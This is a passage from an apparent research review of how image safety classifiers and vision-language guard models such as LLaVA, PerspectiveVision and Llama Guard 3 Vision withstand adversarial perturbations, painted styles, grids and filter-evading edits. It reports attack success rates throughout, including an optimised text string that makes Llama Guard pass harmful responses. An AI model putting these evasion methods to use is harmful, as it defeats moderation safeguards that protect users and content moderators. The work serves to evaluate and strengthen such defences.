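Noise and blur remove information from a picture, but a painted style or a grid layout can cause classifier errors even when the subject remains perfectly clear. Qu and colleagues suspected this from the generated images that classifiers got wrong, and tested it on three classifiers trained only on real images: NudeNet, the LAION detector and Q16.

The researchers started with 40 realistic pictures that these classifiers had correctly flagged, 20 sexual and 20 violent. They used an image generator to turn each picture into six painted versions of increasing strength, and arranged each original into three grids of increasing size, which made 360 variants. They then checked by hand whether the content was still the same, and kept 17 originals with their 153 variants.

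The classifiers generally made more mistakes as the painted style became stronger and as the grids grew. This supports the suspicion, but the test is small. At each strength, a single picture changes the error rate by at least 6 percentage points, and by more if the researchers tested each classifier only on the kind of content it covers, which seems likely.

The design is also biased towards a decline, because the classifiers had got every original right and their accuracy could only stay the same or fall. The painted versions differ from the originals in more than style, because the image generator redrew them. A fairer comparison would involve running the same pictures through the generator without asking for a painting and counting how many classifications changed.

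The grids may have their effect because they reduce the resolution at which the classifier sees the picture. A classifier that shrinks every image to 224 by 224 pixels leaves only 56 by 56 for each tile of a four-by-four grid. If each tile contains the whole picture, the classifier has to recognise it from a sixteenth of the usual number of pixels, while a person looks at the full-size file. If lost resolution is the cause, a classifier that examined the tiles one by one might not have this problem.

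Changes in the scene around an unsafe subject can also affect whether a classifier detects it. *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied these "context shifts" with 36,000 generated images and found that classifiers such as GPT-4o and Gemini missed between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual content.

### Altered images in real use

In 2019, Li and colleagues had already reported that simple image processing changed nearly 100% of the verdicts from the moderation services of five cloud companies, including Amazon and Google. Like the 2026 audit, they counted only images that a service had first flagged, but for some techniques they raised the strength until the attack worked. The 2026 audit found lower rates, but it used different images and required the altered versions to stay similar to the originals, so its figures don't show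 that the services have improved.

The services in that study also missed many unaltered pictures. They recognised between 54 and 95 of 100 pornographic images, and between 30 and 67 of 100 violent ones. Some of the success rates for violence are therefore based on about 30 pictures.

In 2018, Yuan and colleagues collected about 4.04 million images from two Chinese platforms, the forum Baidu Tieba and the microblogging site Sina Weibo, and searched them for pornographic advertisements visibly distorted to evade filters. Their tool flagged 4,353, or about one image in a thousand. This total is approximate, because in a test on 500 labelled images the tool was right about 91% of the images it flagged.

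About half of the advertisements had added noise. Many others had covered areas, rotation or blur, and hundreds combined at least three techniques. Of the 4,353 images, 35.6% got past all four detectors the researchers tried, including Google's service and Yahoo's Open NSFW. The best detector caught only 39.7%. These rates understate how well the detectors worked, because the search left out altered images that all four caught.

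Yuan and colleagues also searched the images they had found for signs of optimised perturbations. They looked for high-quality images with almost invisible changes that evaded every detector, and found none. To check that their tool could detect such images, they made 200 of them to fool Yahoo's classifier, which missed them all. The tool caught 196. The advertisers apparently relied on simple tricks, as one would expect if their customers didn't mind a distorted picture.

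It is uncertain how far this applies today, because the data are from 2018, when fewer people could compute an optimised perturbation than now. The tool searched only for advertisements with text or a QR code, so it would not have found pictures that people altered for other reasons. A small check on Twitter found 6 such advertisements among 80,000 images. Yuan and colleagues think they are more common on Chinese platforms because strict censorship there gives advertisers a reason to disguise them.

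The largest advertising campaign used 1,325 images, and 1,238 of them were altered versions of the same picture. An advertiser who posts many versions can succeed with a transformation that works only some of the time. The audit reports a separate success rate for each transformation, so its figures may greatly understate what someone who tries them all could achieve.

### When "safe" becomes the right answer

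All these success rates depend on the assumption that an unsafe picture stays unsafe after the change, which is false with enough blur. In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, Das, Dang and Lease (2020) asked online workers to sort images into sex and nudity, graphic content, safe content and other. Medium blur lowered the workers' accuracy by about 12 percentage points, and strong blur lowered it by about 27. When workers could uncover parts of the strongly blurred images, their accuracy returned almost to the original level, so the blur had hidden information that they needed.

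It would be unreasonable to blame a classifier for passing a picture in which people can't find anything unsafe. A fairer success rate would leave such pictures out. Let $R$ be the set of flagged images whose unsafe content people still recognise after transformation $T$. Then

$$\mathrm{ASR}_R(T)=\frac{\#\{x\in R : f(T(x))=\text{safe}\}}{\#R}.$$

Suppose a service flags 100 images and passes 40 of them after someone adds noise. If people can no longer recognise the content in 15 of those 40 but still can in the other 85 images, excluding those 15 lowers the evasion rate from 40% to 29% (25 of 85).

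Finding $R$ requires human judges but may not need many images. *ReVision* (2026), a paper on editing unacceptable content out of generated pictures, includes a small test of this kind. People looked at 36 images, half of them edited, and said whether each one contained content from five categories, such as nudity or weapons. The test never included both versions of the same picture, so nobody could recognise an edited image from having seen the original. People recognised the content of the unedited images in 602 of 630 judgements, or 96%. Recognition is thus slightly below 100% even for clear pictures, and a test of altered images should allow for that.

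An altered picture could be recognisable but less harmful, so recognition may still not be the right criterion. Lewitzka and Takarangi (2026) tested whether altering disturbing images makes them less distressing. In two experiments, 309 and 365 people acted as content moderators and viewed images that were blurred, in greyscale or unaltered. The blur was weak enough for people to identify the content. Neither change reduced anxiety, negative mood or intrusive memories of the images, possibly because people imagined the missing details.

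Das and colleagues' results are somewhat more favourable to blur. After the task, 40% of the workers who saw unaltered images agreed that such work would leave them burned out, compared with 16% of those who saw strongly blurred ones. But the workers who saw strongly blurred images also recognised the least. The two studies suggest that blur protects viewers mainly when it hides the content. A filter meant to spare people distress should therefore still block blurred or greyscale pictures that they can recognise.

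Other reasons for blocking a picture lead to different limits. If someone posts an intimate picture to harass a person, much of the harm depends on whether others can identify that person. Blurring only the body would make the picture less explicit but might do little to protect the victim. A hateful symbol keeps its meaning as long as people can make out its shape, even in crude black and white.

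Paintings are the hardest case because people disagree about the label even when nothing is hidden. Qu and colleagues judged pictures by their content and intention, regardless of style, but acknowledged that whether unsafe content remains unsafe in artistic form is an open question. Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024), in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, instead counted all artistic nudity as safe. They tested NudeNet and two other open classifiers on 3,173 nudes from WikiArt, an online art collection, and on 3,043 pornographic images.

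| Classifier | WikiArt nudes labelled unsafe | Pornographic images labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 8.0% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 35.8% | 94.7% |
| Private Detector | 7.4% | 72.2% |

By this standard, NudeNet does well, since it passes 92% of the art and catches 96% of the pornography. Under a rule that treats all nudity as unsafe, the same 92% would count as misses. Private Detector passes slightly more of the art but also more than a quarter of the pornography, so it seems to be more lenient about nudity in general.

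If NudeNet has learned to treat painted nudes as art, its mistakes in the test with painted versions may come from behaviour that Riccio and colleagues would want. Training it to flag more painted nudity could make it harder to evade but also lead it to block more art. In a set of 143 contemporary artworks that online platforms had previously censored, the same three classifiers labelled between 21.5% and 47.9% unsafe.

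The case for leniency is weaker when the painting began as a photograph. Riccio and colleagues defend artistic nudity partly because its creation is consensual. That reason doesn't apply if someone gives an intimate photograph of a real person a painted look to get it past a filter. The result may look just like a legitimate painting, and a classifier that receives only the pixels can't identify its origin.

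## Classifiers built on vision-language models

Classifiers that answer in words looked much more robust than conventional ones when Qu and colleagues attacked both. With ε = 0.01, PGD changed almost every verdict of the five conventional classifiers, but only 29% of LLaVA's on real-world images. Either LLaVA resists these perturbations or the attack failed to find ones that would work. The second explanation is a serious possibility because an attack on a written answer can go wrong in more ways than an attack on a score.

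### From a picture to a written verdict

A vision-language classifier starts like a conventional one, with an encoder that turns the image into numbers. A connecting layer then converts these numbers into the format a language model uses for words, so the model receives the image and the written question as one sequence. At each step of its reply, the language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), then adds one token.

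A vision-language model's reply still has to be converted into a label. Qu and colleagues asked each model three differently worded questions about every image, classified each reply and took the majority verdict. GPT-4V's F1-score varied with the wording, from 0.61 when the question only asked whether the image was safe to 0.68 and 0.71 for the two questions that also defined unsafe content.

An attacker therefore has no single "unsafe" score to lower, and instead has to choose a target text that amounts to the opposite verdict and search for a perturbation that makes this text likely:

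$$\min_{\Delta x}\; -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P\big(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x+\Delta x,\, q\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\Delta x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon .$$

Here $q$ is the question and $y_1,\dots,y_T$ are the tokens of the target text. Each term is large when the model assigns a low probability to the next target token, given the tokens before it.

This loss measures how likely the model is to produce one particular wording, but the verdict depends on what the model writes. If the target is "unsafe", an attack can make that word fifty times as likely and still fail because the model answers "No" and explains that the picture is harmless.

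Qu and colleagues count refusals as "unsafe", so an attack on a safe image succeeds if the model merely declines to answer. An attack meant to get an unsafe image through has a harder task, because it needs a reply that amounts to "safe".

### How much of the advantage depends on one attack

The table shows robust accuracy on real-world images, with the range for the four conventional classifiers that use CLIP.

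| Classifier | Gaussian noise | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.945 | 0.784 | 0.712 | 0.458 | 0.725 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.995 | 0.621 | 0.472 | 0.163 | 0.563 |
| Four CLIP-based conventional classifiers | 0.999–1.000 | 0.497–0.707 | 0.000–0.002 | 0.047–0.423 | 0.413–0.507 |

Qu and colleagues conclude that vision-language classifiers are the most robust, although still vulnerable. For InstructBLIP, this ranking depends entirely on its result under PGD. It scored within the range of the CLIP-based classifiers under FGSM, and worse than three of the four under DeepFool. Without PGD, InstructBLIP would average 0.59, behind MultiHeaded and the LAION detector at about 0.68, while LLaVA would still lead with 0.73.

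The PGD column is also the least reliable. With the same budget and the same maximum of 100 steps, DeepFool changed 25 percentage points more of LLaVA's classifications and 31 points more of InstructBLIP's. PGD therefore missed a successful perturbation within the budget for at least a quarter of LLaVA's images. On the conventional classifiers, DeepFool was the attack that missed perturbations.

At most 46% of LLaVA's verdicts and 16% of InstructBLIP's therefore survive every attack, and the published figures are compatible with zero for both.

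PGD passes one of the standard checks on attack strength, since it changed more verdicts than FGSM, which takes only one step. But on LLaVA, PGD's 99 additional steps raised the share of changed verdicts by only 7 percentage points, compared with 50 to 71 points on the CLIP-based classifiers. It would be more informative to double the number of steps, or to raise the perturbation budget until the attack can erase the picture, but UnsafeBench reports neither check.

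Random noise also had a surprisingly large effect on LLaVA, changing 5.5% of its verdicts, compared with at most 0.1% for the conventional classifiers. Many of LLaVA's verdicts may have been borderline. Alternatively, some may change without any perturbation, for example if the model picks its words partly at random. Repeating the questions with the unaltered images would distinguish between these explanations. If verdicts do change on their own, part of the apparent effect of every attack on LLaVA is not due to the attack.

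### Stronger attacks on LLaVA

Tests of LLaVA on ordinary questions about pictures show how much the choice of attack matters. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) used short PGD searches on a 13-billion-parameter version. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) attacked the 7-billion-parameter version, the size that Qu and colleagues used. Both studies used 500 questions from VQAv2.

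| Study and attack | Limit on the change | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues, PGD with at most 30 steps | 8/255 | 87.4% | 79.0% |
| Fox and colleagues, PGD with 30 steps | None | 87.4% | 51.4% |
| Malik and colleagues, Auto-PGD with 100 steps | 8/255 | 75.5% | 26.3% |
| Malik and colleagues, combined Auto-PGD attacks | 8/255 | 75.5% | 0% |

The last two rows use the same model and budget. In the stronger test, Malik and colleagues attacked several accepted answers to each question instead of one, then repeated the search at higher numerical precision on the images where the attack had failed. The stronger test lowered accuracy from 26% to zero. Across all four question datasets in the study, accuracy fell from 54.5% to 12.5% under the weaker attack and to zero under the stronger one.

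The results of Fox and colleagues are not directly comparable, because their model was larger and they scored answers more leniently. But LLaVA still answered half the questions correctly with no limit on the change, when an attacker can replace the picture completely. This might be partly because a model, like a person, can guess some answers without seeing the picture. The same study tested Llama 3.2 Vision, which answered 33.0% of questions correctly at 8/255 and 36.2% at 16/255. A larger budget can't help the defender. With 500 questions, the difference could be chance, but the attack clearly did not make use of the larger budget.

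Another experiment by Malik and colleagues more closely resembles an attack on a safety verdict. They tried to make LLaVA produce chosen captions, three for each of 25 images, using 10,000 steps per search. Nearly every attempt succeeded, even with changes of 4/255, or about 0.016. Forcing a whole sentence should be harder than forcing a word or two that amount to "safe". Fox and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Schlarmann and Hein, in which changes of 1/255 were enough to control the captions of another open model, OpenFlamingo.

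These results make it likely that LLaVA's 0.712 is mostly due to a weak attack. They don't show what the correct figure would be, because the questions differed from UnsafeBench's and the perturbation budgets in the tests of LLaVA were at least 1.5 times as large.

Malik and colleagues also offer a reason why the language model adds so little protection. They found that the perturbations do most of their damage in the encoder. After the encoder and the connecting layer, the numbers representing an attacked picture had an average cosine similarity of only 0.53 to those for the original, where 1 would mean the same direction. The language model may therefore reason correctly from its input and still give the wrong answer, because that input no longer represents the original picture accurately.

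### PerspectiveVision

Qu and colleagues also built their own safety classifier, PerspectiveVision, by fine-tuning LLaVA on 80% of the UnsafeBench images. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Each training example paired an image with a list of unsafe categories and the correct answer. They varied the lists, so a violent image counted as safe if its list did not include violence. They did not train on adversarial examples.

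PerspectiveVision nevertheless had the highest robust accuracy in the study. On 500 correctly classified images from the remaining 20% of UnsafeBench, it scored 0.986 under noise, 0.960 under FGSM, 0.926 under PGD and 0.936 under DeepFool, an average of 0.952. On the generated images collected by MultiHeaded's developers, its average was 0.912.

This is surprising, because the conventional classifiers also had ordinary training and PGD broke them all. One plausible reason is that PerspectiveVision has larger margins. Its F1-score was 0.844 on the UnsafeBench test images, whereas untrained LLaVA scored 0.549 on the whole benchmark, and noise now changed only 1.4% of the verdicts.

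A larger margin doesn't always make a classifier harder to fool, because training may also have made the score more sensitive to pixel changes.

Overconfidence can also make a model look robust by starving the attack of gradients. That is a less likely explanation here, because the attack aims at the opposite verdict. If $s$ is the raw score for the current verdict and $p$ its probability, the loss for the opposite verdict is $-\log(1-p)$, and its gradient is

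$$\nabla_x\big(-\log(1-p)\big)=p\,\nabla_x s .$$

When the model is almost certain, $p$ is close to 1 and the gradient keeps its full size.

A mismatch in wording is a more likely problem. PerspectiveVision was trained to reply in a fixed format that gives the verdict and the category. Qu and colleagues write that they used the same set-up as for LLaVA. If that included the same target text, the attack was aimed at a reply that the retrained model rarely produces.

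A later experiment shows that PerspectiveVision is vulnerable to larger adversarial perturbations. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) perturbed 750 unsafe images by up to 8/255. They computed the perturbations using LLaVA, not PerspectiveVision. The perturbations raised PerspectiveVision's safety score from 26.5 to 60.7 out of 100, while random noise raised it only to 29.5.

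These scores are probably percentages of images labelled "safe", since they all correspond to whole numbers of images. That would mean PerspectiveVision labelled 199 of the 750 images safe before the attack and 455 after it, so at least 256 of the 551 images it had flagged (46%) were labelled safe after the attack. An attacker with PerspectiveVision's own weights should succeed at least as often. But the perturbation budget was about three times UnsafeBench's 0.01, so PerspectiveVision could still be fairly robust at that smaller budget.

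To determine whether PerspectiveVision is robust, researchers could run a long targeted attack on its own weights, with a target text in the format it actually uses, at several budgets from well below 0.01 up to 0.5. If the attack succeeds on almost every image at 0.5 but on few at 0.01, the robustness is probably real. If it also stops making progress at 0.5, the problem is the search. The perturbations computed on LLaVA at 0.01 are also worth testing. If they fool PerspectiveVision more often than the white-box attack does, the white-box attack is too weak.

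A second comparison, with a conventional CLIP classifier, would show whether the language model contributes to PerspectiveVision's robustness. Qu and colleagues trained such a classifier on the same images, and its F1-score on the test images was slightly higher than PerspectiveVision's, at 0.859, but they report no attacks on it. If it resisted attacks about as well as PerspectiveVision, the robustness would be due to the training images.

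### Llama Guard 3 Vision

In November 2024, Meta published an attack on its own guard model, Llama Guard 3 Vision, which checks conversations with chatbots that accept images. The model labels either the user's prompt (text and an image) or the chatbot's written response as "safe" or "unsafe", and lists the violated categories if it is unsafe. In *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024) used PGD to alter the images in 100 harmful conversations and counted how many the model then labelled "safe".

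| Limit on the change | Harmful prompts missed | Harmful responses missed |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 21% | 6% |
| 8/255 | 70% | 22% |
| 128/255 | 82% | 27% |
| None | 82% | 27% |

Harmful responses were harder to disguise because the attacker could alter only the picture in the prompt. A chatbot's response that explains how to commit a crime is harmful whatever the picture shows, and changing the pixels doesn't change the text.

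A separate attack on text supports this explanation. Chi and colleagues computed a string of characters that made the verdict "safe" more likely. Adding it to the user's prompt raised the share of harmful responses that the model missed from 16% to 30%, and adding it to the response itself raised the share to 75%. So the model is no better at resisting attacks on the text it is judging, but the attacker has less control over that text and would have to get the chatbot to repeat the string in its answer.

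Responses are also easier to judge than prompts. A prompt such as "how do I buy this", sent with a photograph of several objects, may be harmful or harmless, depending on which object the user means. On Meta's full test set, the model caught 62% of harmful prompts and 92% of harmful responses, with fewer false alarms for responses.

Meta recommends running both checks. A conversation then gets through only if it passes both. If the attack was as strong as possible, this would limit the misses at 8/255 to 22 of these 100 conversations. A filter for uploads or generated pictures can't use this protection because it has no written response to judge.

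The attack may not have been very strong. An attack with no limit on pixel changes would normally succeed every time, but the miss rate rose no higher than 82%. This could be because the user's harmful text remained in the input and was sometimes enough for an "unsafe" verdict. It is equally possible that the search ran out of steps, since doubling the limit from 128/255 to 255/255 did not raise the miss rate. More steps or more starting points would show which explanation is correct.

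### A newer guard model for images

*SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a vision-language classifier for images. Users write their policy into the instruction and can add categories without retraining the model. On two test sets that Xu and colleagues built, SafeVision correctly classified 92.0% and 91.3% of the images, compared with 83.4% and 75.8% for GPT-4o. It took about 0.3 seconds per image, a sixteenth of GPT-4o's time.

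In the SafeVision paper's subtitle, "robust policy adherence" means reliably following the written rules, not resisting altered images. The paper's main comparisons cover accuracy, speed and explanation quality, so they can't be used to rank SafeVision against LLaVA or PerspectiveVision under attack.

On UnsafeBench, SafeVision reached an accuracy of 71.4% and GPT-4o 70.3%, but Llama Guard 3 reached only 48.4%. Llama Guard's developers designed it for conversations, and its results on conversations are a poor guide to how well it screens single images.

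### Models that score images

Researchers also use vision-language models as judges that score an image instead of giving a verdict. Wang and colleagues tested two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, with five ways of asking about safety. They perturbed the 750 unsafe images by up to 8/255 with access to the model's weights, but did not tailor the perturbations to any of the five ways of asking. The table gives the average safety scores before and after the perturbations, where 100 means completely safe.

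| How the model judged the image | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Several overall judgements combined | 40.1 → 64.8 | 32.1 → 60.2 |
| One question about harmful content | 62.3 → 83.4 | 46.5 → 86.2 |
| Safety rules split into separate conditions | 59.6 → 60.6 | 81.8 → 98.7 |
| Short request for a score | 78.1 → 80.3 | 27.9 → 83.3 |
| Detailed written policy | 71.3 → 77.2 | 11.2 → 54.9 |

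Every score rose, by between 1 and 55 points. Keeping the exact question secret would therefore not have protected these judges.

The smallest increases do not indicate robustness, because an attacker has little to gain from a judge that already rates unsafe images as safe. With the short request, LLaVA gave the unaltered images 78 points, although all of them were unsafe. Qwen2.5-VL with the detailed policy was by far the best judge before the attack and still gave the lowest score after it, but that score was almost five times as high as before.

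Average scores don't show how many images would cross a threshold. If the average rises from 28 to 83, many images' scores must have changed a lot, but a 20-point rise could come from small changes in every image's score or large changes in a few.

### Whether larger models resist better

Most of these tests used 7-billion-parameter models, which are much smaller than today's best models, but the available evidence doesn't suggest that size alone solves the problem. Bhagwatkar and colleagues (2024), whose work Fox and colleagues review, found that neither a larger language model nor a higher-resolution encoder made open models more robust. This fits the finding that the damage happens mainly in the encoder. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA both use CLIP as their encoder, so the larger language model still receives the same faulty encoding of the image.

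Wang and colleagues tested the effect of model size by computing perturbations on small models and showing the perturbed images to larger models from the same family. These models scored how well a generated image matched its description, not how safe it was. Across six scoring methods, the perturbations raised scores by 1 to 13 points for the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA and by 4 to 11 points for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. With one method, the 32-billion-parameter model's score rose by 11.4 points, nearly as much as the 13.6-point rise for the small model used to compute the perturbations.

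The scores of OpenAI's GPT-5, by contrast, changed by less than one point out of 100 under perturbations computed on the small Qwen model. Wang and colleagues count this as a success because all three changes were upwards, but increases of 0.02, 0.2 and 0.7 points have little practical importance. These particular perturbations hardly transferred, but only OpenAI could test how GPT-5 would respond to perturbations computed with its own weights. Researchers reported in May 2026 that perturbations computed on public models also affected commercial systems.

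### More robust or harder to test

Vision-language classifiers are harder to attack with standard tools because an attacker needs more computing time and has to choose a suitable target text. These obstacles do not prevent attacks that use visible changes such as noise or inverted colours, which need no gradients and worked against commercial services.

The evidence that classifiers built on vision-language models are more robust in the worst case is weak. LLaVA's high score comes from an attack that missed perturbations another attack found, and on other tasks stronger attacks reduced its accuracy to zero. Most of the choices a tester makes, from the target text to the arithmetic precision, can only make a model look more robust than it is. High robust accuracy under a single attack should therefore be treated mainly as a reason to test the model with another attack.

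PerspectiveVision is the only classifier in this group whose robustness is still uncertain. It withstood both DeepFool and PGD at 0.01, while LLaVA without the further training did not, so the training made a difference. If the result holds under a stronger attack, the training images are a more likely cause than the language model, which LLaVA already had.

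## Whether narrow training data explain the weakness

Several open safety classifiers learned from narrow sets of labelled images: Q16 from about 1,500 photographs, MultiHeaded from a few hundred generated pictures, NudeNet from images sorted only by nudity. This may be why they are so easy to fool. Qu and colleagues found that most classifiers were easier to fool with AI-generated images than with real ones, and they recommend adding generated images to training sets. The argument that narrow data cause the weakness has four steps:

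1. If the training images are too alike, a model can separate "safe" from "unsafe" by cues that only accompany unsafe content.
2. Such cues are easy to change without changing what a picture shows.
3. Images unlike the training images lie closer to the decision boundary.
4. Classifiers with narrow training data are therefore easier to fool.

A training set can be narrow because it has few images or because its images lack variety. A set of a million photographs from one website is large but still narrow. Some of the evidence concerns the number of images and some concerns their variety, and neither kind can replace the other.

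### Cues that only accompany unsafe content

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that works on the training images and on test images from the same source, but fails on images from elsewhere. In one demonstration, a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. The training images always had stars in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network learned to use position instead of shape, so it did well on new images with the same arrangement but did no better than guessing when position no longer matched shape.

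Real systems make the same mistake. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data and badly on those from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and this helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others.

Safety classifiers probably use shortcuts too. The LAION detector flagged far more women than men in the ordinary photographs used by Leu and colleagues, which suggests that it treats a woman's presence as a sign of sexual content. All three classifiers that Riccio and colleagues tested flagged contemporary censored art significantly more often than nudes from WikiArt. Style may have influenced these results, although the contemporary works may also have been more explicit.

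More images don't necessarily remove a shortcut. If nearly all cows in a training set stand on grass, a million more images of cows on grass will not teach a network to ignore the grass. Geirhos and colleagues report that even very large datasets usually contain many shortcuts. They add that the usual training loss encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple cue that works.

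### Shortcuts that are hard to change

Such cues are not necessarily easy to change. A cow detector that relies on grass will fail on a beach, but changing each pixel value by 0.01 can't turn grass into sand. Whether a cue holds for images from other sources is a separate question from whether it survives a small perturbation. The table gives an example of each combination, and the two in the last column are hypothetical.

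| | Survives tiny pixel changes | Does not survive them |
|---|---|---|
| Holds for images from other sources | The outline of a body | A faint skin texture found in most photographs |
| Holds only for the training source | Grass behind a cow | Compression traces left by one website |

More varied training images should discourage a classifier from using some cues, but these are not necessarily the cues that small optimised perturbations exploit. Narrow training data can therefore explain the success of such perturbations only to the extent that the classifier relies on cues that belong to both groups.

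Geirhos and colleagues think that shortcuts explain adversarial examples "at least partly", because networks also pick up fine patterns that people can hardly see. The shortcut explanation is stronger for visible transformations, where the attacker can change colour, style or layout by any amount. Qu and colleagues' small test with painted styles and grids fits this explanation.

### How many examples a robust classifier needs

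Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that a training set can be large enough for high ordinary accuracy but too small for robustness. They studied an artificial problem in which each example consists of $d$ numbers. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the example is

$$x = y\,\theta^* + \sigma g ,$$

where $\theta^*$ is the average of the positive class and $g$ is random Gaussian noise. The average has length $\sqrt d$, so its entries have a typical size of 1. The noise level $\sigma$ may be as large as a constant times $d^{1/4}$, so when $d$ is large each number can consist mostly of noise.

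One labelled example is still enough for an ordinary error of at most 1%. The classifier uses $w = yx$ as its weights and labels a new example $x'$ by the sign of $w\cdot x'$. The noise in each coordinate is large, but it mostly cancels when the dot product sums over many coordinates.

Robustness takes more examples. Suppose that the classifier averages $n$ labelled examples to get its weights. It then has a robust error of at most 1%, for perturbations of up to ε per number, if

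$$n \ge c\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

for some constant $c$ (very small ε needs only one example, and the theorem covers ε up to 1/4). At the largest noise level, no method can do much better. With fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, again up to a constant, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of almost 50%.

A rough calculation shows where $\sqrt d$ comes from. Each weight contains noise of size $\sigma/\sqrt n$, and a correctly labelled example has an average score of $d$ in favour of its label. An attacker who knows the weights can lower that score by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, which is about $\varepsilon d\sigma/\sqrt n$ when noise dominates the weights. The attacker can make the errors in the weights add up, whereas they cancel on an ordinary example. The attack therefore succeeds unless $n$ exceeds about $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ grows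 like $\sqrt d$. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples $d$ and so doubles the number of examples needed.

Schmidt and colleagues saw a similar gap with real images. They trained a network on perturbed images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On new images, the network's ordinary accuracy was 87%, but its robust accuracy was 47%, about 50 percentage points lower than on its training images. On a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

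The theorem supports the claim that too few training examples can cause weakness, but not the claim that too little variety can, because its training and test examples come from the same distribution. Its only link to unfamiliar images is that the lower bound still holds if the attacker shifts the mean of the test data by up to ε in each coordinate instead of changing individual examples.

The need for more data also depends on the kind of data. In a second artificial problem, where every number is either +1 or −1, a classifier can undo any perturbation smaller than 1 by rounding each number, so a single example is again enough. Nearly black-and-white images of digits resemble this problem, but photographs don't. Adding a similar rounding step to networks that classify digits greatly reduced the number of training images needed for robustness, but it made no significant difference on the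 photographs in CIFAR-10.

### Whether unfamiliar images lie nearer the boundary

UnsafeBench has 5,060 real and 5,086 generated images, each labeled "safe" or "unsafe". The generated images are noisier and more complex by standard image statistics, and their CLIP encodings form a separate group. Generated images should therefore be unfamiliar to a classifier trained on photographs.

The table compares the two kinds of images. The F1-scores measure accuracy on unperturbed sexual content, and the last column gives robust accuracy under FGSM, a single-step gradient attack.

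| Classifier | Labelled training images | F1-score, real → generated | Robust accuracy under FGSM, real → generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHeaded | Generated | 0.692 → 0.815 | 0.707 → 0.474 |
| LAION NSFW detector | Real | 0.783 → 0.678 | 0.603 → 0.451 |
| NudeNet | Real | 0.650 → 0.596 | 0.105 → 0.076 |
| Q16 | Real | Does not cover sexual content | 0.497 → 0.313 |
| Stable Diffusion filter | None | 0.833 → 0.727 | 0.603 → 0.353 |

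The F1-scores mostly fit the argument. MultiHeaded was trained on generated images and scores higher on them, while NudeNet and the LAION detector were trained on real images and score higher on those. The Stable Diffusion filter is also less accurate on generated images, even though it had no labelled training images, so something else must contribute.

Robust accuracy doesn't fit the argument that narrow training data explain the weakness. Training on generated images made MultiHeaded more accurate on them but gave it no visible protection against attacks. Under FGSM, its robust accuracy was a third lower on generated images than on real ones, and the three classifiers trained on real images had similar drops of 25% to 37%. Under DeepFool, MultiHeaded's robust accuracy fell by half, from 0.321 to 0.157, the largest drop of the five classifiers.

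Generated images may still be unfamiliar to MultiHeaded's encoder. OpenAI trained CLIP on web images before generated pictures were common, and MultiHeaded uses the encoder unchanged. Narrow data could therefore still explain the weakness, but the problem would be in the encoder's training data rather than the labelled images.

Alternatively, generated images may be easier to perturb whatever the classifier was trained on. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which researchers transformed a whole dataset without changing what its images showed. Models trained on the transformed images could have very different adversarial robustness from models trained on the originals. Unfamiliarity can't explain that difference, because the researchers retrained the models on the new images.

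The results under PGD, the stronger many-step attack, don't help to choose between these explanations. Robust accuracy was at most 0.3% for all five classifiers on both kinds of images, so no classifier's accuracy could differ between the two kinds by more than 0.3 percentage points.

### What confidence shows about distance

Qu and colleagues also compared how confident four conventional classifiers were in their labels. The attacks tended to succeed on images that the classifiers labeled with lower confidence, and confidence tended to be lower for generated images than for real ones. They conclude that low-confidence images lie closer to the decision boundary and cross it more easily.

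An image's distance from the decision boundary depends on both the classifier's confidence and how steeply the raw score changes around the image. If the boundary is at a raw score of zero, 95% confidence corresponds to a raw score of 2.9 and 90% to 2.2. When the score is equally steep around two images with these confidences, the 90% image is about a quarter closer to the boundary. When the score is half as steep around the 90% image, that image is farther from the boundary despite its lower confidence.

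The LAION detector's median confidence was similar for real and generated images, but its robust accuracy was 15 percentage points lower on generated ones, so confidence alone does not explain robustness. Qu and colleagues attribute the gap to the loss, which tended to rise more on generated images when FGSM perturbed them.

However, a larger rise in the loss can also reflect lower initial confidence. When an attack lowers the raw score by 1, the loss rises by about 0.08 for an image with 95% initial confidence and by about 0.16 for one with 90%. Showing that the score is steeper around generated images would require comparing images with the same initial confidence. The results for the LAION detector come close to such a comparison, and narrow training data are a plausible explanation for its weakness.

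Some evidence supports the claim that unfamiliar images lie nearer the decision boundary. Qu and colleagues showed that classifiers are less confident about generated images and that these images are easier to attack with one gradient step, but MultiHeaded's results suggest that unfamiliar labels are not the reason.

### The labelled set and the encoder

The number of labelled training images explains little of the difference between classifiers. Qu and colleagues report that NudeNet was trained on more than 300 times as many images as MultiHeaded, yet it was much easier to fool with FGSM. MultiHeaded's pre-trained encoder may explain its greater robustness, but the two classifiers differ in too many other ways to be sure.

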